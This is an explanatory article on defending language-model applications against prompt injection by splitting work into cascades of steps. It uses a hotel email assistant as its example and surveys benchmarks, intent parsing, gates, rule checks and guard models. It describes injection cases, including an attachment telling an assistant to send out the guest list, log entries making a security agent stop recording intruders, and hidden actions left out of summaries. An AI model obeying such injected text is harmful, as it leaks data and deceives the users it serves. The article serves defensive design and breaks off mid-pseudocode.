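# Cascades of language-model steps for detecting intent and resisting prompt injection

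## Language-model cascades and prompt injection

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A call is one exchange in which software sends text to a model and gets its output back. A language-model cascade is a program that makes several calls and uses the output of one in the next. For example, an early call might work out what a customer wants, and a later call might write the reply. Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses language models, in which text makes a model carry out a task that its developer or user did not authorise.

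A hotel might use a language model to read guests' emails and attachments, draft replies, and change bookings. The hotel could build this as a single call that reads everything and acts, or as a cascade in which one step reads and another acts. In a cascade, hostile text has to get from the step that reads it to the step that can do damage, and how hard that is depends on what the first step passes to the second.

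### What a call receives

For each email, the hotel's program assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available actions, the booking record, the guest's message and the text of any attachment. The program joins these into one string, which the model receives as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model then produces its output by predicting one token at a time. Developers usually put markers between the parts, but the model receives these as tokens too.

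In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) found it somewhat surprising that people programmed GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, by joining strings of text. A translation service needed only a fixed instruction followed by the customer's text. If the customer typed a new instruction, the model could follow it instead of translating it.

Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A vulnerable website pastes a visitor's entry into a database command, so an entry written in the right form can become part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Willison hoped language models could similarly take instructions in one slot and data in others. In April 2023 he added a note that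 this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C argues that a database engine can enforce a distinction between commands and data, while a language model has no such distinction to enforce. Developers can label the data or train a model to prioritize their instructions, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work and don't create a boundary inside the prompt. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C doubts that this one can. He advises designers to reduce both the chance of an attack and the harm it can do,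 and to avoid using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection the user writes the hostile text, while in indirect prompt injection the text sits in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the attacker may have no access to the system. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction. David C's example of the indirect kind is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's model will score. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point describes a company that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Intruders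 put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, and the agent that read it in the logs stopped recording their activity.

A jailbreak, by contrast, is a request written to make a model produce content its safety rules forbid, such as directions for building a weapon. The person who writes it is usually the user, who wants the output. An injected task may break no content rule. The hotel's assistant is meant to change bookings, and a change is an attack only when someone with no right to the booking causes it. A filter that looks for dangerous content can therefore work as designed and still let a prompt injection through.

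Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, since injected text can use jailbreak methods or be meant to elicit forbidden content. They also looked more alike in 2022 than they do now. Models had no tools then, so an injection could do little beyond eliciting prohibited text or corrupting a classification, as Jeremy McHugh recalls in Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* (2026).

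### Where the name comes from

McHugh runs Preamble, a security company in Pittsburgh. While testing GPT-3 in the spring of 2022, its staff found that a user's text could override the instructions they had set. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported this privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI acknowledged the report within half an hour. McHugh called the attack "command injection" in a patent application.

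He also argues that training models to follow instructions created the weakness, because a model that merely continues text has no rules to override. That seems to me too strong for the simplest cases, because a developer can give such a model a task by showing it examples, and later text can still divert it. But instruction training did make diverting a model as easy as writing a command.

The term "prompt injection" first appeared on 13 May 2022, ten days after the report, in a post by a user with the handle himbodhisattva. Willison credits that post, which came four months before his own. He popularized the term, although Wikipedia names him as the coiner. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples of the attack on GPT-3, and the next day Willison, apparently unaware of the earlier post, proposed the name and explained why developers should worry. Within days, people were using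 the attack on a recruitment startup's bot that answered any public mention of remote work. They made it post whatever they liked.

Jon Cefalu of Preamble reported the prompt injection flaw in May 2022, and Goodside made it public in September. Selvi (2022) gave this sequence by December in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, and it still holds. Preamble had published its correspondence on 22 September.

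### The problem in 2026

The best models have become much harder to hijack, but a successful hijacking now does more harm. Both changes show up in a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if it made the model perform a specific harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, left no sign of it in the reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message in the inbox causes the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that looks normal.

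The participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates do not predict how often a real hotel's assistant would fail, because the participants could read the conversation in advance and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would have to find out.

Gray Swan has kept the competition going, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. There is also a benchmark of the same name, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced figures from it in July. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts. Within fifteen attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 43.9%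 for the weakest GPT-5.6 variant. Even at a rate of 0.2%, if a program that reads mail from strangers received a thousand messages as good as the benchmark's, about two would succeed.

Attack success rates also fall for agents that operate a web browser. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 without added safeguards, compared with 0.5% with them. Anthropic's system card, the developer's own test report, gives a rate of 3.70% for Opus 5 without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, presumably with safeguards on.

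The headline's "solved" is best not taken too literally, because a model's failure rate varies greatly from test to test. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser evaluation without safeguards, with a failure rate of about 1%. But *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a study of injections into documents that models use to draft compliance paperwork, found that Sonnet 5 failed 10.7% of the time.

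*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that four categories of injection each worked on Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so some other category must have worked far more often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, failed 89.7% of the time. Attackers also succeed more often when they persist. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of ready-made attacks succeeded on average against agents that researchers had retrained to resist injection, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks.

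Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter under his post objected that the paper behind the general claim concerns jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might yet keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. This is a fair objection to calling prevention impossible, but it is little help to a hotel that has to use the models on sale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security foundation OWASP, still called the problem unsolved in June and stressed that an injection can now set off a chain of real actions, where it once produced a bad answer.

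### What a cascade is

Wu, Terry and Cai (2022), in *AI Chains*, define chaining as breaking a complex task into smaller steps, where an independent run of a model completes each step and the output of one or more steps becomes input for the next. In their example of rewriting a blunt review of someone's presentation, one step splits the review into separate problems, a second suggests remedies for each, and a third composes a friendly paragraph. They took the idea from crowdsourcing, where organisers cut a job into pieces small enough for one worker. Their 20 test users mostly got better results with chaining. A step can also classify its input first, so that the program can send different requests down different paths or stop one that makes no sense.

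*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a cascade mathematically as a probabilistic program (one whose variables take their values by chance) in which some variables are strings drawn from a language model. The model assigns a probability to every string that could follow its prompt, and the program draws one. This definition includes a single model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The narrower case of separate calls, each with its own prompt, is the interesting one for security.

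Their basic example has a question, a "thought" and an answer. Put a parsed record in place of the thought, meaning a description of the request in set fields, and call the request Q, the record R and the answer A. Then:

p(A, R | Q) = p(R | Q) × p(A | R, Q)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor comes from the parsing step, which turns the request into a record, and the second comes from the answering step. The probability of an answer, regardless of the record, is the sum of this product over all possible records. No program can compute that sum when the records are strings, so a working cascade typically samples one record and continues with it, even if it contains mistakes.

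The second factor still contains Q because the answering step sees the original request alongside the record. If the developer withholds the request from that step, the factor becomes p(A | R), and the request, including any attacker's text in it, can affect the answer only through the record.

A gate between steps checks the record and adds another factor, the probability that the record passes. If the record fails, the program can abort, ending without an answer. Dohan and colleagues did something like this when they had two copies of a model play Twenty Questions and dropped a game early if the guesser produced something other than a question.

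Suppose a hostile attachment corrupts the record 10% of the time, the gate passes 30% of corrupted records, and 90% of those lead to a harmful action. The attack then succeeds in 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 2.7% of cases. But each factor depends on what came before it. If the gate is also a language model that reads the attachment, an attacker can write one text to fool both models, and the 30% pass rate may rise towards 100%.

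In machine learning, "cascade" can also mean a setup in which a cheap model answers first and the program passes hard cases to a more expensive one. This saves money but does not divide the task, and the more expensive model may receive the same hostile text as the cheap one.

### One email, handled two ways

A guest writes to a hotel that her flight has moved and asks to shift her booking by a day. She attaches a notice from a travel site. She hasn't noticed that it contains an instruction telling the hotel's assistant to send the week's guest list to an outside address. The guest is the user, and she has authority only over her own booking. This is indirect injection because someone else wrote the instruction and it arrived in the attachment. If she had typed it into her message herself, it would be direct injection.

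With one call, the model receives the hotel's instructions, the guest's message and the attachment together, and it has tools to change bookings and send email. A good model will probably move the booking and ignore the rest. Otherwise, it may move the booking, send the list, and write the guest a polite confirmation that mentions only the new date. The program could inspect each action before performing it, but a single call leaves no separate statement of the guest's request to compare the action with.

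In a cascade, the parsing step reads the message and the attachment but has no tools. It fills in a record with the intent (change of date), the booking number and the new arrival date. Ordinary code then checks that the booking belongs to the sender and that a room is free, and passes the case to staff if either check fails. The answering step receives the record but not the attachment. It can only change that booking and draft a reply to that guest.

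The demand for the guest list fails because the record has no field for it and the second step has no means of carrying it out. A more modest attack could still cause the parsing step to enter the wrong date, or a cancellation instead of a change, and either would look like a valid request for a booking that really is hers. If the hotel adds a free-text field for special requests, as most hotels would want to, that field can also carry the hidden instruction to the second step.

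---

Correction: two sentences above came out garbled and need replacing.

- In "Where the name comes from", the sentence beginning "That seems to me-too strong" should read: "That claim is too strong for the simplest cases: a developer can set a plain text-continuing model a task by example, and later text can still divert it."
- In "The problem in 2026", the sentence beginning "I would not read" should read: "The headline's 'solved' needs caution, because a model's rate changes a great deal with the test."

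## Extracting context, intent and setting from a request

In the hotel's cascade, the later steps work from the record that the parsing step writes, so a mistake in the record can easily become a mistake in the booking. The record must cover the intent (what the person making the request wants done), the context (the earlier conversation and any material that came with the request) and the setting (the application's purpose, the user's role and the actions available to that user). A model has to work out the intent from the guest's words, but the hotel's software already has the setting and much of the context and should fill them in itself.

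### What the parsing step receives

The program gives the parsing step the guest's new message, the earlier emails in the thread, the text of any attachment and a list of the intents the service can handle. It prompts the model to describe the request without answering it, to take the intent only from the guest's own message, to use attachments only for facts such as a flight time, and to ignore any instructions in them.

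A model must recognise which text doesn't count before it can ignore it, and smaller models often fail to. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports a test in which six open models judged whether a passage applied to a question. Each model saw 200 passages that did not apply, and overall the models recognised 62% of them. Gemma-3-12B recognised 194, Llama-3.1-8B only 65, and a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, the largest of the six, 91. The test used misleading facts, and an attacker who could choose the wording freely might fool the models more often. The hotel can rely less on this judgement by using one call to pick the intent from the guest's message alone and another to read the attachment and return only a flight time.

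No model needs to infer the setting, because the booking system can look up which account sent the message, which bookings belong to it and what a guest may do with them. If the model inferred these from the email, anyone could claim to be the night manager and the model could not check. Ordinary code should therefore fill in the role and permitted actions after the model has finished, so that the model's output cannot overwrite them. A guest's login is a good basis for this, and better than an email address, which senders can forge.

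Even when the role is right, the user may have authorised less than her role allows. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of mistakes that agents make without any attacker, describes a user who asks for a comparison of three hotels and an agent that books one. In other examples, the agent sends a message when the user asked only for a draft, or books a room for 1,200 yuan when she set a limit of 800. So the parsing step should also record what kind of action the user wants (an answer, a draft or an actual change) and any limits she has set.

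### The record for one email

Suppose the guest whose flight has moved has a booking from 12 to 15 June. A good record of her request to shift it a day later might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Value | Who fills it in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | guest | application | her login |
| Permitted actions | change her own booking; draft a reply to her | application | hotel's rules |
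| Current stay | 12 to 15 June | application | booking database |
| Intent | change dates (other options: cancel, ask a question, make a special request, outside the service) | parsing step | her message |
| Kind of action | make the change | parsing step | her message |
| Object | booking 4471 | parsing step | her message |
| New arrival | 13 June | parsing step | her message |
| Reason | flight moved | parsing step | her message and the attachment |
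| Missing information | new departure date | parsing step | none |

The departure date is blank because most guests who wrote this would mean the whole stay, but some would have a fixed flight home and mean only the arrival. The source column is there because a date the guest typed deserves more trust than one that appears only in the attachment. But the model fills in that column itself, so an attachment that can corrupt a date can also corrupt its source. It would be more reliable for code to collect the dates in the guest's own message and let the model choose among them.

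Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, built agents for biomedical software along these lines. Code turns each decision into a multiple-choice question, with options drawn from the request and the tool's description. The list of tools also includes "none of these", and the list of values includes "not specified". The model gives every option a probability and writes no text. Across 10,888 tool calls, these agents never invented a value, whereas agents that wrote their calls as text invented at least one value in 5.5% to 19.7% of calls, depending on the model.

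The zero follows from the design, because the model can't pick an option that isn't on the list, though it can still pick the wrong one. Tzanis and Klontzas measured errors, not resistance to attack. If the hotel's code also collected dates from the attachment, an attacker's date would become one of the options.

### Requests that fit no listed intent

Intent classification means assigning a message to one item on a fixed list of intents. Out-of-scope detection means recognising that a message fits none of them. Most datasets before 2019 tested only classification, because every example matched a listed intent. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, now known as CLINC150, that tests both.

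Paid online workers wrote short requests to an assistant, of which 22,500 fit one of 150 intents, such as transferring money or telling a joke, and 1,200 fit none. Some of the 1,200 came from workers who tried to write a request for a listed intent and missed. Others came from prompts about topics outside the list, though only about 69% of the requests written for those prompts fit none of the intents.

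Larson and colleagues measured accuracy on requests with known intents and recall on out-of-scope requests, meaning the share that a system flags. They chose recall because a missed out-of-scope request gets a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only leads the system to explain what it can do or ask the user to try again. After training on the dataset, BERT, a leading model at the time, classified 96.9% of requests with known intents correctly but flagged only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. The best recall of any system was 66%, which required extra out-of-scope examples in training.

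If a program has to assign every message a known intent, an unexpected message will look ordinary. Suppose a guest asks whether the hotel can accept a parcel the day before she arrives. Without an "outside the service" option, the model might choose "change dates" because the message mentions a date. The record passed to the next step would look valid, and nobody at the hotel would learn what she wanted. A hostile message asking for something strange, which staff would particularly want to see, would be hidden in the same way. The extra option keeps odd requests visible, but it does nothing against an attacker who wants an ordinary date change. Larson and colleagues add that flagged requests show developers what to build next.

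### How well language models do this

A language model can do both jobs from a list of intents in its prompt, without training on examples. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tests this on CLINC150. It compares Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on the dataset.

In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) gave GPT-4o a harder version of the test. They left half the intents off the list and counted requests for the omitted intents as out of scope, so that the unknown requests resembled the known ones. They also built a small cascade in which a trained classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o accepts or rejects it.

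*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) used 6,492 messages from real users of a commercial dialogue system with 42 intents. In the setup shown here, a trained classifier picks three candidate intents, and the small open model Llama 3.1-8B chooses one or rejects all three.

| Study | Method | Requests | Known intents | Out-of-scope recall |
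|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and colleagues | BERT, trained | CLINC150 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Rodrigues and Vas | RoBERTa, trained | CLINC150 | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Rodrigues and Vas | Claude Haiku 4.5, list only | CLINC150 | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| Sali and Toraman | GPT-4o, list only | CLINC150, half the intents hidden | 88.5 (F1) | 82.9% |
| Sali and Toraman | GPT-4o checks a classifier | CLINC150, half the intents hidden | 95.8 (F1) | 96.8% |
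| Zaera and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B as released | real users | 76.8% | 40.3% |
| Zaera and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B, trained further | real users | 85.6% | 69.8% |

The figures for known intents are accuracies, except that Sali and Toraman report F1, which combines precision and recall. For out-of-scope detection, precision is the share of flagged requests that were out of scope.

Claude flagged far more of the out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa did, but it also wrongly rejected more ordinary ones. The F1 scores that Rodrigues and Vas report imply a precision of about 84% for Claude and 98% for RoBERTa. On those figures, Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 ordinary requests and RoBERTa about 10. A hotel could accept Claude's error rate, since staff would handle an extra 3.5% of ordinary emails by hand. In the study by Zaera and colleagues, about half of the flagged messages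 actually had a known intent, both before and after the extra training.

Rodrigues and Vas also split the 150 intents between two imaginary applications. RoBERTa, trained on one application, scored zero on the other because it can only output labels from its training. Claude scored about 94% on both when given each application's list of intents. This difference would matter to a hotel that adds spa bookings in the summer and has no old messages about them to train on. Claude took about a second per request and RoBERTa about two milliseconds, but the extra time doesn't matter for email.

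The number of known intents matters too. When Sali and Toraman raised it from 37 to 112, GPT-4o's out-of-scope recall fell from 91.0% to 78.1%, even with ten examples of each intent in the prompt. With the classifier in front, recall fell only from 97.9% to 94.9%. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On a set of banking queries, telling GPT-4o to be sceptical of the classifier's proposal raised recall from 62.7% to 84.0% but lowered the F1 score on known intents from 93.0 to 89.7.

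A developer who tests only known intents could miss a model's failure to detect out-of-scope requests. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, tested models on conversations with a receptionist robot in a hospital. Llama-3 70B classified 87% of the known requests correctly, but its F1 score for out-of-scope requests was 6 out of 100. The dataset has only 29 conversations, so the exact numbers mean little, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

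Results also vary with the data. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. On a simple set of seven intents, 32 of the models scored above 80%. On messages from users of a fantasy cricket app, with 53 intents, the best model scored 53.7%.

Larger models have trouble with some kinds of intent as well. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) combined 49 datasets and found that all 20 models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, had F1 scores below 60%, compared with an estimated 81% for people. But many of its questions, such as why a scientist cited a paper or what the writer of a propaganda article wanted, are very different from working out the intent of a message to a hotel. The options also always include a correct answer, so the benchmark doesn't test out-of-scope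 detection.

Most of the out-of-scope figures come from models that are no longer the best available, and progress has been quick. Sali and Toraman measured an F1 score of 71.6 for GPT-4o on out-of-scope banking queries, while earlier researchers measured 33.8 for GPT-3.5, though with somewhat different prompts and data. A hotel would do better to test its chosen model on its own old emails than to rely on these numbers.

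### Two intents, unclear intents and unforeseen requests

Guests often ask for two things at once, such as moving a booking and adding a cot. Most of these tests give each message a single label, which Sali and Toraman call unrealistic. In Rodrigues and Vas's test on ATIS, an older set of airline queries with compound labels such as "flight and airfare", Claude often returned sensible combinations that weren't on the official list. This partly explains why it scored 84.1% to RoBERTa's 95.9%.

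The hotel's record can avoid this by holding several intents, each with its own object and dates. If one request depends on another, as when a guest wants to cancel only if the hotel can't move her booking, the record also needs to hold the condition. Otherwise a later step might move the booking and then cancel it.

Other messages contain a single ambiguous request. "Can I leave on Sunday?" could be a question about the hotel's rules or a request to change the booking. Models tend to confuse similar intents like these. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 models on voice-assistant commands and found that, for 21 of them, the most common error was confusing "play music" with "music query". They suspect that the labels themselves overlap, because models from many developers made the same mistake. The hotel should therefore first check its own list of intents and define each one so that it is distinct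 from the others. If a message is still unclear, the record should keep both readings.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky, 2025) describes a test of whether a model responds to what people want or to how they phrase it. The tester gives the model several wordings of the same request, which should produce consistent outputs, and requests with different intents, which should produce different outputs. Among five LLaMA and Gemma models, the larger ones generally depended more on intent and less on wording, although the gains were uneven and often modest. The hotel could test its parsing step the same way with a few dozen reworded emails.

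The designer will also fail to foresee some harmless requests. A guest might ask the hotel to keep her insulin in a fridge. The parsing step should mark this as outside the service and pass it to staff, without treating the guest as a suspect. An out-of-scope request is harder to spot when it looks like something the service does, such as a date change for a booking that only the travel agent can alter. Tzanis and Klontzas found that every agent they tested struggled most with requests of this type, where a tool performs the task but not on the user's input.

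An agent can also fail by rejecting valid requests. The multiple-choice agents declined 87.0% to 94.5% of the 307 out-of-scope requests and failed to act on only 1.0% to 3.3% of the valid ones. Among the agents that wrote text, the two that declined most often failed to act on 24.3% and 36.5% of valid requests. A hotel assistant with failure rates like these would be safe enough, but staff would have to answer much of the mail themselves.

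### When to ask the guest

The parsing step should produce a question for the guest when different answers would lead to different actions and neither the message nor the hotel's software provides the answer. If the guest forgets her booking number but has only one booking, the software can look it up. The missing departure date does require a question, because only she knows when she wants to leave. A question by email may take a day to answer, so the hotel shouldn't send one about a detail that it can easily correct later.

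*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends naming the missing or ambiguous fields, asking only for what the next step needs, and restating the action that will follow. The hotel might ask, "Would you like to leave on 15 June as planned, or on 16 June? Once you reply, we'll move your arrival to 13 June." Asking early matters because, as *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes, an agent often can't reverse its actions, so admitting a mistake afterwards doesn't repair it. By the time the guest notices the wrong departure date, the hotel may have sold the final night of her stay to someone else.

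Language models often fill in missing information when they should ask for it. Tzanis and Klontzas tested 174 requests that left out a required value. The text-writing agents handled at most 5.7% of them correctly, and one invented the missing value in 62.1% of cases. The multiple-choice agents correctly reported the gap in 86.2% to 93.7% of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the text-writing agents, which ran on models small enough for a single graphics card and were not instructed to ask about missing values. Still, it suggests that developers who want an agent to ask questions have to build in that step. The multiple-choice agents ask with a fixed template that contains only the missing field's name and description, so an attacker's text cannot get into the question.

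### Rewriting the input before answering

A looser approach does without set fields and has the model write a cleaner version of the input. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, do this in two steps. The model receives a context x and writes a new context x′ that leaves out irrelevant material. It then produces the answer y from x′ alone:

x′ ~ S2A(x), then y ~ LLM(x′)

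The symbol ~ means "drawn from", S2A is the model prompted to rewrite x, and LLM is the model answering as usual. The answering step never receives x, just as the hotel's never receives the attachment.

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which a user asked a question about an American actor and added an opinion about the answer. LLaMA-2-70B-chat agreed with the user, but answered correctly after the first step had removed the opinion. The method also beat ordinary prompting on question answering, maths word problems and long-form writing when the input contained opinions or irrelevant information. In a related method, *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), the model rewords the question before answering it. This may make a vague question clearer, but it isn't meant to remove anything.

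These experiments date from 2023, and newer models may be harder to distract and so gain less from a rewrite. The method also depends on the model recognising what is irrelevant, and the *MisleadQA* results show that several newer open models are still bad at that. A rewrite can also remove too much. If a guest changing her dates mentions that her mother uses a wheelchair, that detail looks irrelevant, but it matters if the hotel has to give them a different room.

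Rewriting the input is a weaker defence against prompt injection than extracting a record with set fields. The rewriting model reads the hostile text in full and produces free text, so an injected instruction can pass into the new version as if it were part of the request. The hotel's "special request" field has the same weakness, but it is only one field.

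## How a step validates its input and when it aborts

The parsing step can fill in every field of its record and still misread the guest's email, and a hostile attachment may have altered the record. The program should therefore put a gate between the steps. A gate can check the record's format, apply rules written in ordinary code, compare the record with data the hotel trusts, or use a second model to evaluate it.

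### Output format

A format check tests whether the record has the right fields, each with the right kind of value. It would reject "next Tuesday" as an arrival date, or an intent that isn't on the hotel's list. Developers write these requirements in a schema, and code can check a record against it almost instantly. Many providers also offer constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing any token that would break the schema.

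A record can fit the schema and still be wrong. If the parsing step writes 13 July when the guest asked for 13 June, the schema will accept it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this gap on a test of whether models call the right software function with the right arguments. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid output every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing it raised the share of valid outputs by 15.5 percentage points but accuracy by only 5.5.

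Requiring a format can also make a model's answers worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that six open models averaged 61.5% on reasoning problems when they answered freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, even though the researchers gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell further, to 55.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format.

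The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step thinking for these tests, which probably affected the results. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models reasoned in ordinary text before writing their answers in JSON, and enforcing the format raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. The hotel could likewise let its parsing step write notes before it fills in the record. The program should delete the notes before the next step, because free text can carry an injected instruction.

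Models can also fail when a schema is very large. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that models produced no valid output for a 369-field schema for company filings, even in the providers' own structured-output modes. The hotel's record is much smaller, with nine fields.

### Rules in ordinary code

Code can also check values against each other and against the hotel's policies. The departure must come after the arrival, a stay can't exceed 30 nights, and a reply can go only to the guest's own address. These rules catch any violation the developer can state exactly, and no wording in an attachment can change them, but they miss whatever the developer didn't foresee. They take almost no compute to run, but someone has to maintain them, and rigid rules also stop some harmless requests (false refusals), such as one from a guest who wants to stay for six weeks.

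Rules that search for suspicious wording are less reliable than rules about values. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested 174 rules that look for patterns in the actions an AI agent proposes, such as a command to delete a database. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that the rules' developers had used to tune or extend them. In a third collection, mostly about cloud systems that the rules didn't cover, they missed 52.9%, although nobody had written those actions to evade them.

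### Prompt Control-Flow Integrity

*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete gate built from rules about wording. The gate sits between an application and its model and labels each part of the prompt with its source. The system's instructions rank highest, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's text and then any retrieved documents. Text from a lower-ranked source may supply content for the task but must not override text from a higher-ranked one.

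The gate makes three checks:

1. A lexical check searches the user's text and the documents for suspicious phrases, such as attempts to obtain secrets. It produces a risk score but can't block a request by itself.
2. A role-switch check looks for text that imitates the label of a more privileged source. The gate can strip out the false label and forward the rest, an outcome called "sanitise".
3. A hierarchical check searches the lower-ranked text for forbidden instructions and blocks the request if it finds one.

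If none of this leads the gate to sanitise or block a request, it allows the request through unchanged.

Alam and colleagues tested the gate on 50 harmless requests and 100 attacks they had compiled themselves. It intercepted every attack and no harmless request, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. The gate is fast, but its perfect scores are weak evidence. The rules match set phrases, and Alam and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrased attack might get past them. Sanitised attacks also counted as intercepted, even though the rest of their text goes on to the model, and the test did not measure whether a model would obey that text.

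The sample is also small. Zero false refusals in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, or almost 600 in 10,000 emails. For example, the system could wrongly refuse a guest who forwards a scam email and asks whether the hotel sent it, because her message could contain the phrases that the third check blocks.

### Comparison with trusted records

Code can use the hotel's database to check things that a schema can't. It can look up whether booking 4471 belongs to the account that sent the message, whether its current dates match the record, and whether a room is free for the new dates. This catches a booking number that the model misread or invented, and it stops a guest from changing someone else's stay, however persuasive her email is.

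The lookup misses any harmful change that the guest would be entitled to make, such as cancelling her own booking. The database also can't confirm facts it doesn't hold, such as when her flight lands. A note that a guest typed when she booked is still untrusted text, even though it is stored in the hotel's own system.

Lookups are fast, so most of the effort goes into connecting the cascade to the database and keeping the data current. The code should repeat the lookup just before it changes the booking, because someone else may have taken the room while the email waited.

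### Judgement by a second model

A second model can catch mistakes of meaning. Given the guest's message and the record, it might detect that she asked to move her booking but the record lists the request as a cancellation. Researchers call a model used for such checks a judge, and a model trained specifically to flag hostile text a guard.

Judges miss many actions that should be blocked, even when nobody tries to hijack them. Yang gave four models the text of proposed actions and asked for a verdict on each. Of the 560 actions that a gate should have blocked, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 10.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17.0%. Of the 379 harmless actions, Haiku wrongly objected to 4.7% and Sonnet to 1.1%.

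Those rates can change without any decision by the developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly objected to 6 of the harmless actions in one run and to 76 in another, where Yang presented the cases differently. In another run, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service answered 50 of the 112 batches with Opus 4.8, and usually the only notice was in the log of each call. The hotel should record which version gave each verdict and repeat its tests when the version or the prompt changes.

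Guards can be cheaper than general-purpose judges, but their accuracy depends heavily on the input. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison by the developers of a competing guard, found that Llama-Guard-4-12B flagged 24% of harmless messages and missed 16% of hostile ones on one test set. On another, it flagged 5% and missed 69%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested a guard on attacks and on harmless prompts that contained attack-like language. With its threshold set to flag at most 1% of the harmless prompts, the guard caught none of the attacks.

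*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven guards on legal contracts with hostile clauses added. Some guards flagged nearly every contract, others flagged almost none, and none clearly beat a simple search for suspicious phrases. A guard's score for an altered contract depended strongly on its score for the original, so the guards were reacting largely to the document's style. A hotel that wants to test a guard should run it on its own emails, with and without an injected instruction.

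A judge adds a model call for each message. Claude Haiku 4.5 took about a second per call in Rodrigues and Vas's test, roughly 25,000 times the median delay of Alam and colleagues' rules. Someone in a live chat might notice the delay if several judges run one after another. Running them at the same time limits the delay to that of the slowest judge, but the hotel still pays for them all.

### From checks to outcomes

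A gate needs more outcomes than pass and stop, because many faulty records come from honest requests. For the hotel's email, the control flow might look like this:

```
record = parse(email)
if record does not fit the schema:
    record = parse(email, schema error)      # repair and retry, once
    if record still does not fit:            SEND TO STAFF

if the rules never allow this action:        ABORT
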